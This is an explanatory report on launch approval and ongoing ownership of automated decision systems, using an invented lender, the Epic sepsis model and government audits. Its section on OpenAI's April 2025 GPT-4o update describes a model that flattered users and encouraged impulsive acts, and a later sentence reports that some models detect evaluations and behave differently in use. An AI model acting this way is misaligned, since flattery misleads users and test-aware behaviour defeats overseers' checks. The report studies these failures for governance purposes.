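# Deployment readiness and operational readiness for automated decision systems

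## Ready to launch and ready to run

An automated decision system consists of software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or cases, and the staff and procedures around it. The software may follow written rules or use a model that has learned patterns from past cases. Lenders use such systems to grant loans, insurers to settle claims, and tax offices to pick returns for audit. The definition includes staff because they affect the outcome. If one clerk never overturns the software's refusals and another overturns half of them, applicants with similar cases can get different decisions.

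*Deployment readiness* is the judgement, made at launch, that an automated decision system has passed the tests and received the approvals it needs to go live. *Operational readiness* is the judgement that the organisation can run the system safely over time, which means that someone owns the outcomes, someone checks quality, and someone can intervene. The two differ more in subject than in timing, since an organisation can (and probably should) ask about running the system before it launches. Launch tests show how the system behaved on the test cases. A system can do well on all of them before the organisation has settled the staffing and authority needed to notice poor performance months later and act on it.

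### Two terms without an agreed meaning

Neither "deployment readiness" nor "operational readiness" has one agreed definition for automated decision systems. Even for the narrower task of monitoring these systems, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the common terminology as nascent.

Engineers used the term "operational readiness" before it was applied to AI. In NASA's *System Engineering Handbook*, an operational readiness review examines the system as deployed, including hardware, software, personnel, procedures and user documentation. The US Department of Energy's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart* (2026), which covers the department's more hazardous nuclear facilities, is similar. Reviewers look at personnel, procedures, programmes and equipment. In each area they check that the procedures define roles and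 responsibilities, that there are enough qualified people, and that periodic assessments will confirm continued performance. A designated line manager then authorises the start. Most of these checks concern running the plant, though the review takes place before it starts. *Operational Readiness Reviews (ORR)* (2022), from Amazon's cloud business AWS, uses the term more narrowly, for checks that keep online services available. A loan system could be available all year and still make wrong decisions the whole time.

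Writers on AI separate deployment readiness from operational readiness in several other ways. Some start from technology readiness levels, a scale of technical maturity that engineers devised mainly for hardware. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on military systems, objects that a model can reach level 7, which means a prototype works in its operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

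Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, separate the readiness of a model from that of the institution that has to "govern, operate, and sustain" it. They draw on two projects in a large public school system. One estimated young children's body measurements from photographs. The team was developing a model within two months, but needed more than six further months to extend data collection to other schools because it had to negotiate approval and access at each site. The other project analysed children's reading aloud for early signs of learning difficulty. Before any wider rollout, internal reviewers wanted rules on who could see the risk scores and a formal process for referring children the system had flagged. Two anonymised cases can't show how common these problems are, and both are favourable cases in which the institution noticed its gaps and held back. Legara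 and colleagues treat all these conditions as part of readiness to deploy, so they place staffing and oversight under readiness to launch rather than readiness to run.

Bousetouane (2026), in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith*, prefers the term "production readiness", which covers ownership, monitoring and rollback (a return to an earlier version) as well as behaviour under test. Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, whose software computes the readiness score the paper proposes, so the definition's close fit with the product warrants some caution. Alsayed (2026), in *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, treats deployment readiness as a status that an organisation keeps revising as new findings and repairs come in. In this account, monitoring alone isn't enough, because someone also has to decide whether conditions are still acceptable.

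These writers disagree mainly about which checks belong under which term, and none of them thinks that good test results are enough. The classification matters to someone reading an approval document, because a page headed "operational readiness" may record a thorough review of the servers and nothing else.

### The parts of a decision system

Take an invented lender that makes consumer loans and receives 10,000 applications a month. Its system has six parts.

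The *inputs* are what the lender knows about an applicant from the form, credit record and bank statements. A *model* turns these into a score, here an estimate of the chance that the applicant will default. Other systems use written *rules* instead, and many use both. A *threshold* turns the score into a decision. The invented lender has two thresholds. The system approves applications that score below the lower one, declines those above the upper one, and sends the rest to staff. The *action* is the payment or the refusal letter. The *human reviewer* is the staff member who decides the cases between the thresholds. The *outcome* is what happens afterwards, here repayment or default.

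Thresholds get less attention than models, perhaps because they look like a setting. But if a manager raises the lower threshold, several hundred people a month who would have gone to a reviewer may now get a loan automatically, even though the model is the same one that passed its tests.

| Route at the invented lender | Applications a month | Who decides | What the lender learns later |
|---|---|---|---|
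| Automatic approval | 7,000 | Software | Repayment or default, 12 months after approval |
| Automatic decline | 2,000 | Software | Nothing |
| Sent to staff | 1,000 | Human reviewer | Repayment or default, for the loans that staff approve |

In nine cases out of ten, no person looks at the application. Testing before launch predicted that 4% of the automatically approved loans would default, or 280 of the 7,000 approved each month.

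Common practice in running machine learning covers only part of this chain. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), a guide that grew out of work with Swedish companies, public agencies and research institutes, reports that most frameworks stop once engineers have deployed a model and are monitoring it technically. The guide adds two stages, application and usage, and counts fully automated decisions under usage. It also argues that roles and decision authority have to change before such decisions have any effect. For the invented lender, this means tracking what happens to the loan as well as the model's score.

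### Labels and drift

A *label* is the true outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid or defaulted, which someone can use to check the decision. *Label delay* is the time between the decision and when its true outcome is known. At the invented lender it is 12 months, the short end of the 12 to 36 months that *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives for consumer credit. A companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026), calls this interval the "blind period".

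Some labels never arrive. Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that lenders see outcomes only for the applicants they accept, so the model's own decisions determine which outcomes are missing. The invented lender automatically declines 24,000 people a year, and its repayment records would look the same even if half of them would have repaid. Any accuracy figure it calculates from accepted applicants alone may therefore be biased.

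*Drift* is a change after launch that makes the system's behaviour or accuracy differ from what the organisation approved. It has two main kinds:

- *Input drift* is a change in the kinds of cases the system receives. Example: a price-comparison site starts sending the lender far more self-employed applicants.
- *Concept drift* is a change in how inputs relate to outcomes. Example: rents rise, and people with the same income and debts as last year's borrowers default more often.

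In the standard notation, X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Following earlier work, *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) defines input drift, which it calls covariate or virtual drift, as a change in P(X), the mix of cases, while P(Y|X), the chance of each outcome given the inputs, stays fixed. Concept drift is a change in P(Y|X). The paper calls a change in P(Y), the overall share of each outcome, label shift. It uses "drift" alone to mean concept drift, but not everyone does, so it is worth checking which kind of change a drift report covers.

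The overall default rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by group size, so either kind of drift can change it. Suppose 80% of the invented lender's automatically approved borrowers are salaried and default at 3%, and the other 20% are self-employed and default at 8%. The overall rate is then 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 8% = 4%, the same as the rate predicted in testing.

If the self-employed share doubles to 40% and each group defaults at the same rate as before, the overall default rate becomes 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 8% = 5%, or 350 defaults from a month's loans. This is input drift, and anyone who counts the applications in each group can see it in the first week. If the mix stays the same but the two groups' default rates rise to 5% and 10%, the overall rate becomes 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 10% = 6%, or 420 defaults. Counting applications won't reveal this change, which is called concept drift.

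Solozobov ran a version of this on 1.37 million real loans from Lending Club, a US lender. The experiment introduced concept drift without changing the applicants' features, then compared four measures that need no labels, covering the inputs, the scores and the model's confidence. None of them moved in any time window. This was to be expected, since the measures don't use outcomes, and Solozobov presents the result as a check on the structure of the problem. Real concept drift is probably messier. A rise in rents would also change who applies for loans, which might leave some trace in the inputs, but a lender can't count on that.

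Bad loans accumulate during the delay. By the time the invented lender's first loans reach their 12-month mark, it has approved 84,000 automatically. At the predicted 4% default rate, 3,360 of them would default. At 6% from the start, 5,040 would. The lender would have made 1,680 more bad loans than predicted before it had a single label. Monitoring missed payments would give it an earlier hint.

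Data corruption resembles drift but calls for a different response. Suppose a data supplier starts putting monthly income in the field for annual income. The inputs change even though the applicants are the same. Sadeghian and colleagues class this as data corruption and warn that adapting the model to it is an error, because the model would learn the fault.

### What a launch approval can leave open

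*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), a paper on the software development lifecycle, formally defines what it means to pass a launch test. The organisation picks a set of evaluation cases, some measures of quality and a limit for each measure. The versions of the system that stay within all the limits make up the "acceptance region". A launch test is a gate that estimates, from a finite sample, whether a version is in this region. The gate is sound at level δ if the chance that it accepts a version from outside the region is at most δ. With δ at 0.05, an unacceptable version has at most a one in twenty chance of passing.

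A pass is a judgement with a known chance of being wrong, even on the day it is made. Because the world keeps changing, a version that was inside the region at launch can also fall outside it later without being modified. Alenezi concludes that the aim is to keep the system inside the region at all times, not just to reach it once. That seems right, but someone has to do that work, and Alenezi's formal description of a system lists code, data, features, model, prompts and computing environment, but no people. A gate that examines only those items can apply its criteria correctly and still accept a system that nobody is looking after.

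An approval of that sort leaves open who owns the outcomes, who checks the quality of the decisions, and who intervenes when something goes wrong. An approval process could include these questions, and the nuclear order comes close to doing so, but an organisation can leave them out without failing any test.

The invented lender might test its model on past loans that the developers kept out of training and find a predicted default rate of 4%, within the credit committee's limit. The software handles a simulated month of 10,000 applications, security testers find nothing serious, and lawyers clear the wording of the refusal letter. The committee then signs off. These results are all accurate and useful.

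Then the system goes live. The head of lending sponsored the project, the data team built the model and the committee approved it. If defaults climb to 420 from a month's loans, each of them can reasonably blame the other two, because nobody made any of them responsible for the results. The developers have moved on to another project. The dashboard shows uptime and the number of applications, and both look fine. Reviewers see only the 1,000 cases a month that the system had difficulty classifying, so they can't tell how the other 9,000 are turning out. When the first labels arrive in month 13, nobody is assigned to compare them with the 4%.

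An engineer can turn automatic decisions off, but nobody has told the engineer when to do so or whose permission is needed. Turning them off would also send all 10,000 applications a month to staff who now handle 1,000. The lender could still rerun its launch tests and pass them all, because they cover only software, past loans and a letter. A reviewer using the Department of Energy's list would have had trouble much earlier, when confirming that roles were defined or that there were enough qualified people.

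## Reading the launch approval: what the tests cover

The invented lender's committee signed off on a file with four pieces of evidence in it, all favourable. To see how far each one reaches, a reader can ask which population it covers, which period, which version of the system, and which part of the chain from inputs to outcome. With a few more invented details filled in, the file looks like this:

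| Evidence | Population | Period | Version | Part of the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default test (4% predicted) | Past borrowers, 80% of them salaried | Loans made 13 to 24 months before launch | Model 1.0, thresholds as first proposed | Model, lower threshold, repayment |
| Load test | 10,000 made-up applications | One simulated month | Software as launched | Software only |
| Security test | No applicants | Two weeks before launch | Software as launched | Software only |
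| Legal review | Everyone who gets a refusal letter | The law on the day of the review | Final wording | One action |

Only the default test checks whether the decisions are good. It covers people whom the lender's earlier process accepted. Because labels take 12 months to arrive, even the newest loans in the test were more than a year old at launch.

Readers can easily skim past the version column because version numbers usually refer only to the model. Suppose the committee raised the lower threshold after the test, so that 500 of the 1,000 applicants who would have gone to staff each month now get loans automatically. If 10% of those 500 default, the lender can expect 280 + 50 = 330 defaults from 7,500 automatic loans, or 4.4%, rather than the 4% in the file, which applies to the old threshold.

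A pass that was accurate when the committee read it can stop applying in four ways:

- The live cases differ from the test cases.
- The organisation tested the model, but not the staff and actions around it.
- Performance decays after launch.
- The approval rested on conditions that nobody put into practice.

### When live cases differ: the Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells health-record software to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic had built the model using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of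 Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The usual measure for such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random scoring gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on the records of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine. These patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It still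 raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, and only 843 of those, about one in eight, involved sepsis. The model caught just 183 sepsis cases in which the patient had not received timely antibiotics, which are the cases where an alert could have helped most.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis. He explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and removed scores that came after a clinician had already acted. So the hospitals, the years and the label all differed between the two evaluations, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the fall. A reader of an approval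 file should therefore check what the testers counted as the outcome, as well as whose cases they used.

The sepsis model did no better than chance when researchers used only data from before patients received treatment or medical tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Some of its apparent skill may have come from data showing that doctors already suspected sepsis.

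However, a separate evaluation that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes found an AUC of 0.83, and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after the alerts began. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) caution in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that this before-and-after comparison was open to bias, partly because staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases.

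### What evaluations of the later version found

Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own patients. Epic's own tests at three sites gave an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside evaluations came close to those figures. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems that had tuned the model and put it into use. Version 2 performed better than version 1 at every site.

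Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on patients at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts health system, and ran it silently, producing scores that clinicians didn't see. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the untuned version at three Boston-area hospitals, also silently. The table gives results under a similar definition of sepsis. Its last column uses a threshold at which the model catches about 60% of cases.

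| Evaluation of version 2 | Encounters | Tuned locally | AUC per hospital stay | Share of alerted patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | Yes | 0.89 | 20% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 14.5% |

Most alerts are false even though the AUCs are good, because sepsis occurred in about 3% of encounters in all three studies. Even a small error rate among the other 97% produces more false alerts than true ones.

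The four sites that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied also needed very different thresholds. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that borrowed another's setting could miss many more patients than it expected, or alert on far more. Someone approving the model for an emergency department would also want to know that the figures leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which the model needs to score them reliably.

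Staff were already seeing the alerts during the study, which is hard to avoid in a live system. An alert may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers then used to identify sepsis, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The effect may be small, because sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had previously used alerts from version 1.

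More than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025. The 2026 results are not evidence about that version, even though the product has the same name.

### When nobody tested the staff and actions

Tuttle and colleagues scored the model in two ways. The usual method takes the highest score from a patient's stay, or from the hours before sepsis began, and measures how well it separates patients with sepsis from the rest. But nurses get alerts one at a time. When the researchers tested how well each hour's score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the average AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one.

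They then simulated a common workplace rule, under which an alert silences further alerts on the same patient for eight hours. The AUC dropped to 0.53. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and the rule then suppresses the later, useful one. The size of these drops may not carry over to other hospitals, since Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 for individual predictions with a locally trained model. But the muting rule isn't part of the model, so a test of the model's scores alone would not measure the rule's effect.

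The invented lender's file has the same gap. Suppose the software originally refers 1,000 applicants a month to staff, and 120 of them would default if they all got loans. Careful reviewers approve 600 of the 1,000, and 36 of those approved default. Hurried reviewers approve 900, and 99 default. The model is the same in both cases, and its test result is equally valid.

### When performance decays

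Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tried to measure how models age. They used 32 datasets from four fields: weather, waiting times at hospital clinics, flight delays and share prices. On each they ran four standard types of model (penalised linear regression, random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network), which gave 128 pairs. They trained a model on one year of data, tested it on data from some number of days later, and repeated this 20,000 times with random dates and ages. Their measure was the relative error

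E(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where t₀ is the date of training, dT is the model's age in days and MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Quality degraded in 91% of the pairs. Some models declined slowly, while others worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. In other cases the typical error stayed low but the spread of errors widened. Degradation also depended on the type of model. On one dataset, a neural network broke down after about a year, while a linear model stayed accurate.

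The 91% figure is often quoted, but it is narrower than it sounds. It comes from simulated deployments in which nobody retrained or repaired anything. All the models predicted quantities, such as minutes of delay, rather than yes-or-no decisions, and 26 of the 32 datasets concerned flights or shares. The figure also counts mild decline and collapse together. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026), a review of AI for examining tissue samples, warns against reading it as the share of pathology tools that will degrade, and the same caution applies to lending.

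Vela and colleagues also argue that model ageing is separate from data drift, partly because they chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. That claim seems too strong, since those datasets could still contain slow concept drift.

Evidence from live systems is scarcer. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, with their models and thresholds fixed. Kopanitsa tracked both AUC and calibration, which is how well predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

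| System | AUC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnostic support in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk prediction from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

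In the first two systems, the ranking of patients held up for months while the risk estimates became inaccurate. This would matter to a lender because it sets its thresholds at particular levels of risk. Taken alone, a calibration slope of 0.71 means that people with a predicted risk of 5% have an actual risk of about 11%. A lender that monitored only the AUC, which measures ranking, would notice little wrong while it approved them.

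Kopanitsa found that worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patients, which suggests that how staff and computers record information matters a lot. But the study covered only four anonymised systems in one place, and it excluded any system whose operators often retrained it or adjusted its thresholds. The drop between validation and the first six months may also reflect unusually favourable validation data rather than decay, though the further decline after that is harder to explain this way. Dutta and colleagues, by contrast, detected no drift in their silent test, but it lasted less than six months.

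### When nobody meets the conditions

Approvals often come with conditions. The invented lender's committee might have approved the system provided that the data team compares defaults with the 4% every month and the lending department hires two more reviewers. Such conditions are easy to find in a file because they are written in the future tense. For each one, a reader can look for a name, a date and proof that it was met.

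There is little direct evidence on how often organisations drop these conditions, but two large public bodies provide some indirect evidence. England's National Health Service has two clinical safety standards for digital products, one for the manufacturer and one for the organisation that deploys the product. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025) surveyed NHS organisations and got usable data from 147 of them, on 9,292 deployed technologies. At the median organisation, only 25.6% of the technologies had documented assurance under both standards, and across the survey thousands were in use without it. Most of these products probably don't make decisions about people, and a missing report doesn't prove that nobody did the safety work.

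*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, required US federal agencies to adopt minimum safeguards by 3 April 2026 for AI with significant effects on the public, including testing before launch, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes and a way to appeal. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others still had items outstanding or had reclassified their uses of AI, and a few appear to have missed the deadline. Reclassifying a system can be a fair correction, but it can also remove a requirement that nobody has met.

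### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sometimes a launch file includes no test for the problem that later appears. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. ChatGPT is a chatbot, not an automated decision system, but OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of a launch decision.

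The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety checks focused mostly on harm by malicious users. However, some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, but no launch test measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the favourable results and launched because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

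The A/B test was probably weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and OpenAI believes this helped make the model more agreeable. Its A/B tests draw partly on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to please people in training would do well in the tests too.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it started a full return to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted only about five days, partly because ChatGPT had so many users (500 million a week, according to the company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*) and partly because the fault was visible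 in the answers themselves. A fault in a lending system can take longer to notice, because a bad loan looks like a good one until the borrower stops paying.

### Would better testing close the gap?

All these cases arguably call for better tests before launch, and for GPT-4o that is largely true. A sycophancy test might well have caught the fault, and OpenAI has since been adding one to its launch process. But the company had already overruled a warning, so it has also committed to blocking launches on testers' judgement even when the metrics look good. It accepts that its tests "won't catch everything". Rao and colleagues add that some models can detect when they are being evaluated and may behave differently in use.

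Better testing helps most with the problem of live cases that differ from test cases. Before deciding whether to use the model, Mass General Brigham learned from a silent run that, at a balanced threshold, the model would flag 21% of encounters and staff would have to assess about nine patients to find one with sepsis. A hospital that had done this first would have been prepared for Michigan's 2021 result. The invented lender could also run its model silently on live applications, and would see within weeks whether the mix of applicants matched the file. However, it would have to wait a year to see whether they repaid, and a silent run can't cover applicants who start arriving after it ends.

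A silent run doesn't test the staff and actions around the model, because it deliberately leaves them out. Dutta and colleagues warn that good silent performance doesn't necessarily mean that patients benefit. A pilot with real reviewers, real alerts and the real muting rule could expose many of these faults before a full launch. I expect it to reveal less about workload, since people in a closely watched trial may take more care than they do a year later.

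 That is a reason to repeat the check once the novelty has worn off.

Decay is harder to test for, but Vela and colleagues propose running their ageing test before launch. The lender could train its model on loans from several years ago and check how well it predicts the outcomes of loans from each later year. The results would help the lender choose the more stable of two models and decide how soon to check again. The test can't reveal a change that hasn't happened yet, such as next year's rise in rents, so it can help the lender slow decay or prepare for it, but not prevent it.

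Testing the model cannot show whether people will meet the conditions of its approval. The committee can enforce conditions that apply from the first day, such as having the two reviewers in place, by refusing to launch until they are met. The comparison of defaults with the 4% is not due until month 13, so at launch the committee can check only that someone has been assigned to do it and given enough time.

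## Naming the person who answers for outcomes

An organisation can assign people only to the systems it knows it has, so it needs a register before it fills any roles. The register lists its automated decision systems, with people's names next to each one.

### Building the register

A 2023 California law requires the state's Department of Technology to list each year the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use or plan to use. A system counts as high-risk if it assists or replaces human judgement in decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, such as who gets credit, housing or health care. The first list was empty. According to the department's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies answered its survey and none reported a high-risk system.

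A year later, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six systems in use. Three guide decisions about prisoners and people on parole, two look for cheating by university students, and one flags possible fraud in unemployment claims. Most of the increase probably came from better reporting. Johnson points out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that the prison department has used one of the six, an assessment tool called COMPAS, for at least a decade.

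The department attributes the change to closer questioning of agencies. An opinion piece by two researchers, CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), suggests that agencies faced little questioning the first time. The researchers requested the data behind the first report and received one spreadsheet, with "no" beside every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used".

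The second survey also had a weakness. The department interviewed the agencies that reported a high-risk system, and six of them then withdrew seven systems because they decided the systems didn't meet the legal definition. The department describes no such interviews with agencies that answered "no". Checks like these work well for removing entries that don't belong, but they are poor at finding missing ones. The two researchers say that a tool affecting home care for disabled people is still missing, and that an agency faces no penalty for leaving a system out.

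An organisation compiling its own register can reduce this problem by asking about decisions instead of software. If the invented lender asks its departments whether they use AI, it will hear about the loan model. If it asks what decisions they make about customers and where they get the scores or rankings they use, it may also hear about a rule that blocks suspected fraud and a spreadsheet staff use to choose which late payers to call first. Each entry can then record what the system decides, whom it affects, which version and thresholds are in use, and who supplies it.

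California's entries cover purpose, data and safeguards in some detail, but they name an agency rather than a person. The Australian government's AI policy goes further by requiring agencies to name an accountable owner for each use of AI it covers, as well as an official responsible for the policy across the agency.

### Five roles to fill before launch

The *outcome owner* is the named person who answers for how the system's decisions affect people and the organisation. *Stop authority* is the power, held by a named person, to restrict, roll back or halt the system without further approval. These two roles need support from three others: someone who keeps the software working, someone who checks the decisions, and someone who deals with suppliers.

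| Role | Decides | Budget | Information | At the invented lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome owner | Whether results are acceptable, and what to change if they aren't | Yearly upkeep, repairs and compensation | Defaults, complaints and appeals, beside the figures the committee approved | Head of lending |
| Technical owner | How to repair, update and restore the software and its data feeds | Engineers' time, computing and testing | Faults, version history and planned changes | Lead engineer on the data team |
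| Quality checker | Which decisions to examine, and when to report a problem | Time to read cases | Individual decisions with their inputs, and outcomes as they arrive | Senior analyst in the risk department |
| Holder of stop authority | When to restrict, roll back or halt | Staff to handle applications in the meantime | Alarms and the quality checker's reports, directly | Head of risk |
| Supplier contact | When to raise a fault, and whether the supplier has met its terms | Fees, and time to test the supplier's changes | The contract, change notices and fault reports | Purchasing manager for credit data |

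The lender's register would list these people by name, with a deputy for each. Job titles alone aren't enough, because a title stays in the register when the post is vacant.

Suppose the roles are filled and default rates rise as in the earlier example of concept drift. In month 13, the analyst compares the first month's loans with the prediction and reports 140 more defaults than expected. The head of lending then has to decide what to do. One option is to lower the threshold. Another may be to accept a 6% default rate, if the interest on the other loans covers the losses, but then the head of lending has to defend that choice. If the head of lending does nothing, the head of risk can restrict automatic approvals.

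The owner works in the lending department because the choice is about lending. The data team can make a model more accurate, but it can't determine how many bad loans the company should tolerate or how many good applicants it should reject to avoid those loans.

One person can hold several roles in a small organisation, but it's risky for the same person to be both outcome owner and quality checker. A head of lending with a target for loans made this year has a reason not to look hard for defaults that will appear next year. The invented lender's analyst therefore reports to the head of risk.

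Whoever assigns this responsibility can easily forget to allow time for it. Reading 200 of the 9,000 automatic decisions each month, at half an hour each, takes the analyst 100 hours, well over half of a full-time job. An analyst who gets this work on top of an existing job will probably drop it in the first busy month.

### How a profitable system lost its owner

Gorman (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, gives a refereed account of a system he built that its users later shut down. It forecast demand for a client organisation and recommended how to allocate capacity. Gorman leaves out the industry so that readers can't tell themselves the lessons apply only to someone else.

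The system started well. It was simple enough that users could explain its recommendations, and they trusted it. A formal audit by management found that it saved more than 20 times its development cost in the first year. At this stage it was clear who owned the system, and the people around it caught problems early.

The system then ran for more than two years without interruption. Because it had no visible problems, managers reasonably moved people to work that seemed to need them more, and monitoring became less frequent. Meanwhile, the organisation kept adding features, such as finer geographic breakdowns and a module for tracking strategic targets. Each feature was easy to justify, but together they made the system so complicated that users had to take its recommendations on faith.

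Then a recession came. The company let Gorman go to save money, and some months later the recommendations began to look wrong. The system had learned from several years of fairly stable demand, and it kept forecasting demand that no longer existed. Its forecasts had once erred in both directions, but now they were consistently too high, and nobody was tracking them. The system also overvalued capacity because it still assumed capacity was scarce. No one left in the organisation could explain what it was doing. Users quickly lost confidence, managers shut it down, and staff went back to their old rules of thumb.

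Gorman's main remedy is to assign an owner before launch. This person regularly monitors performance, understands the system's inner workings, is the first contact for users' concerns and can call on the developer for harder problems. In the table above, the outcome owner, quality checker and technical owner share these duties. Splitting the duties may suit a lender with 10,000 applications a month better than giving them all to one person, as long as the outcome owner makes sure they all get done.

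He also recommends budgeting for upkeep before the project begins, at 15% to 20% of the development cost each year. He calls this the standard expectation for analytical software but cites no evidence. If the invented lender's system cost $500,000 to build, upkeep would come to between $75,000 and $100,000 a year, and that budget might not also cover the analyst. The 1,680 extra bad loans that the lender could make before its first labels arrive would cost $3.36 million, assuming a loss of $2,000 each.

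This is one developer's recollection of his own system, and outsiders can't check it without knowing the organisation. He admits to some self-interest in advising companies to keep the original developer on a retainer. It's also hard to know how much difference an owner would have made. An owner tracking the forecasts would have noticed they were always too high and could have corrected them or warned users, but a company cutting staff in a recession might well have cut the owner too.

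A lender could be in a worse position than Gorman's client, whose users saw every recommendation and eventually noticed that something was wrong. At the invented lender, nine out of ten decisions are made without any employee seeing them, so no employee would notice a problem with those decisions and report it.

Leadership changes pose a related risk. Gorman observes that new managers may see only the cost of a system that quietly prevents a problem, and remove it without knowing what it was for. A line in the register explaining why the organisation built the system and what it replaced would help them.

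### Vacant posts at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, found a similar loss of attention in a much larger organisation, the Department of Defense. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, examines how the department carries out its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy, which it calls Responsible AI. A central office writes the guidance, and the armed services and defence agencies have to apply it.

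A working council has brought these bodies together since 2021. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), citing GAO's findings, reports that the council didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four of the bodies told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. For example, when Air Force officials were building their own oversight structure, they had trouble learning what others were doing. The council has since resumed meeting, but it still has no charter to set its responsibilities or how often it meets, and GAO warns that it could lapse again.

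The central office was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorised ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but by February 2026 the office had filled three. Its officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The DoD Inspector General had already found that delays in issuing key documents left the office's roles unclear to the people who dealt with it.

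GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, including the Army, the Navy and Cyber Command, and asked each about one use of AI. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said the system's outputs would be continuously monitored after deployment, and three didn't know. Six said their offices had identified operational risks, and four said they had not.

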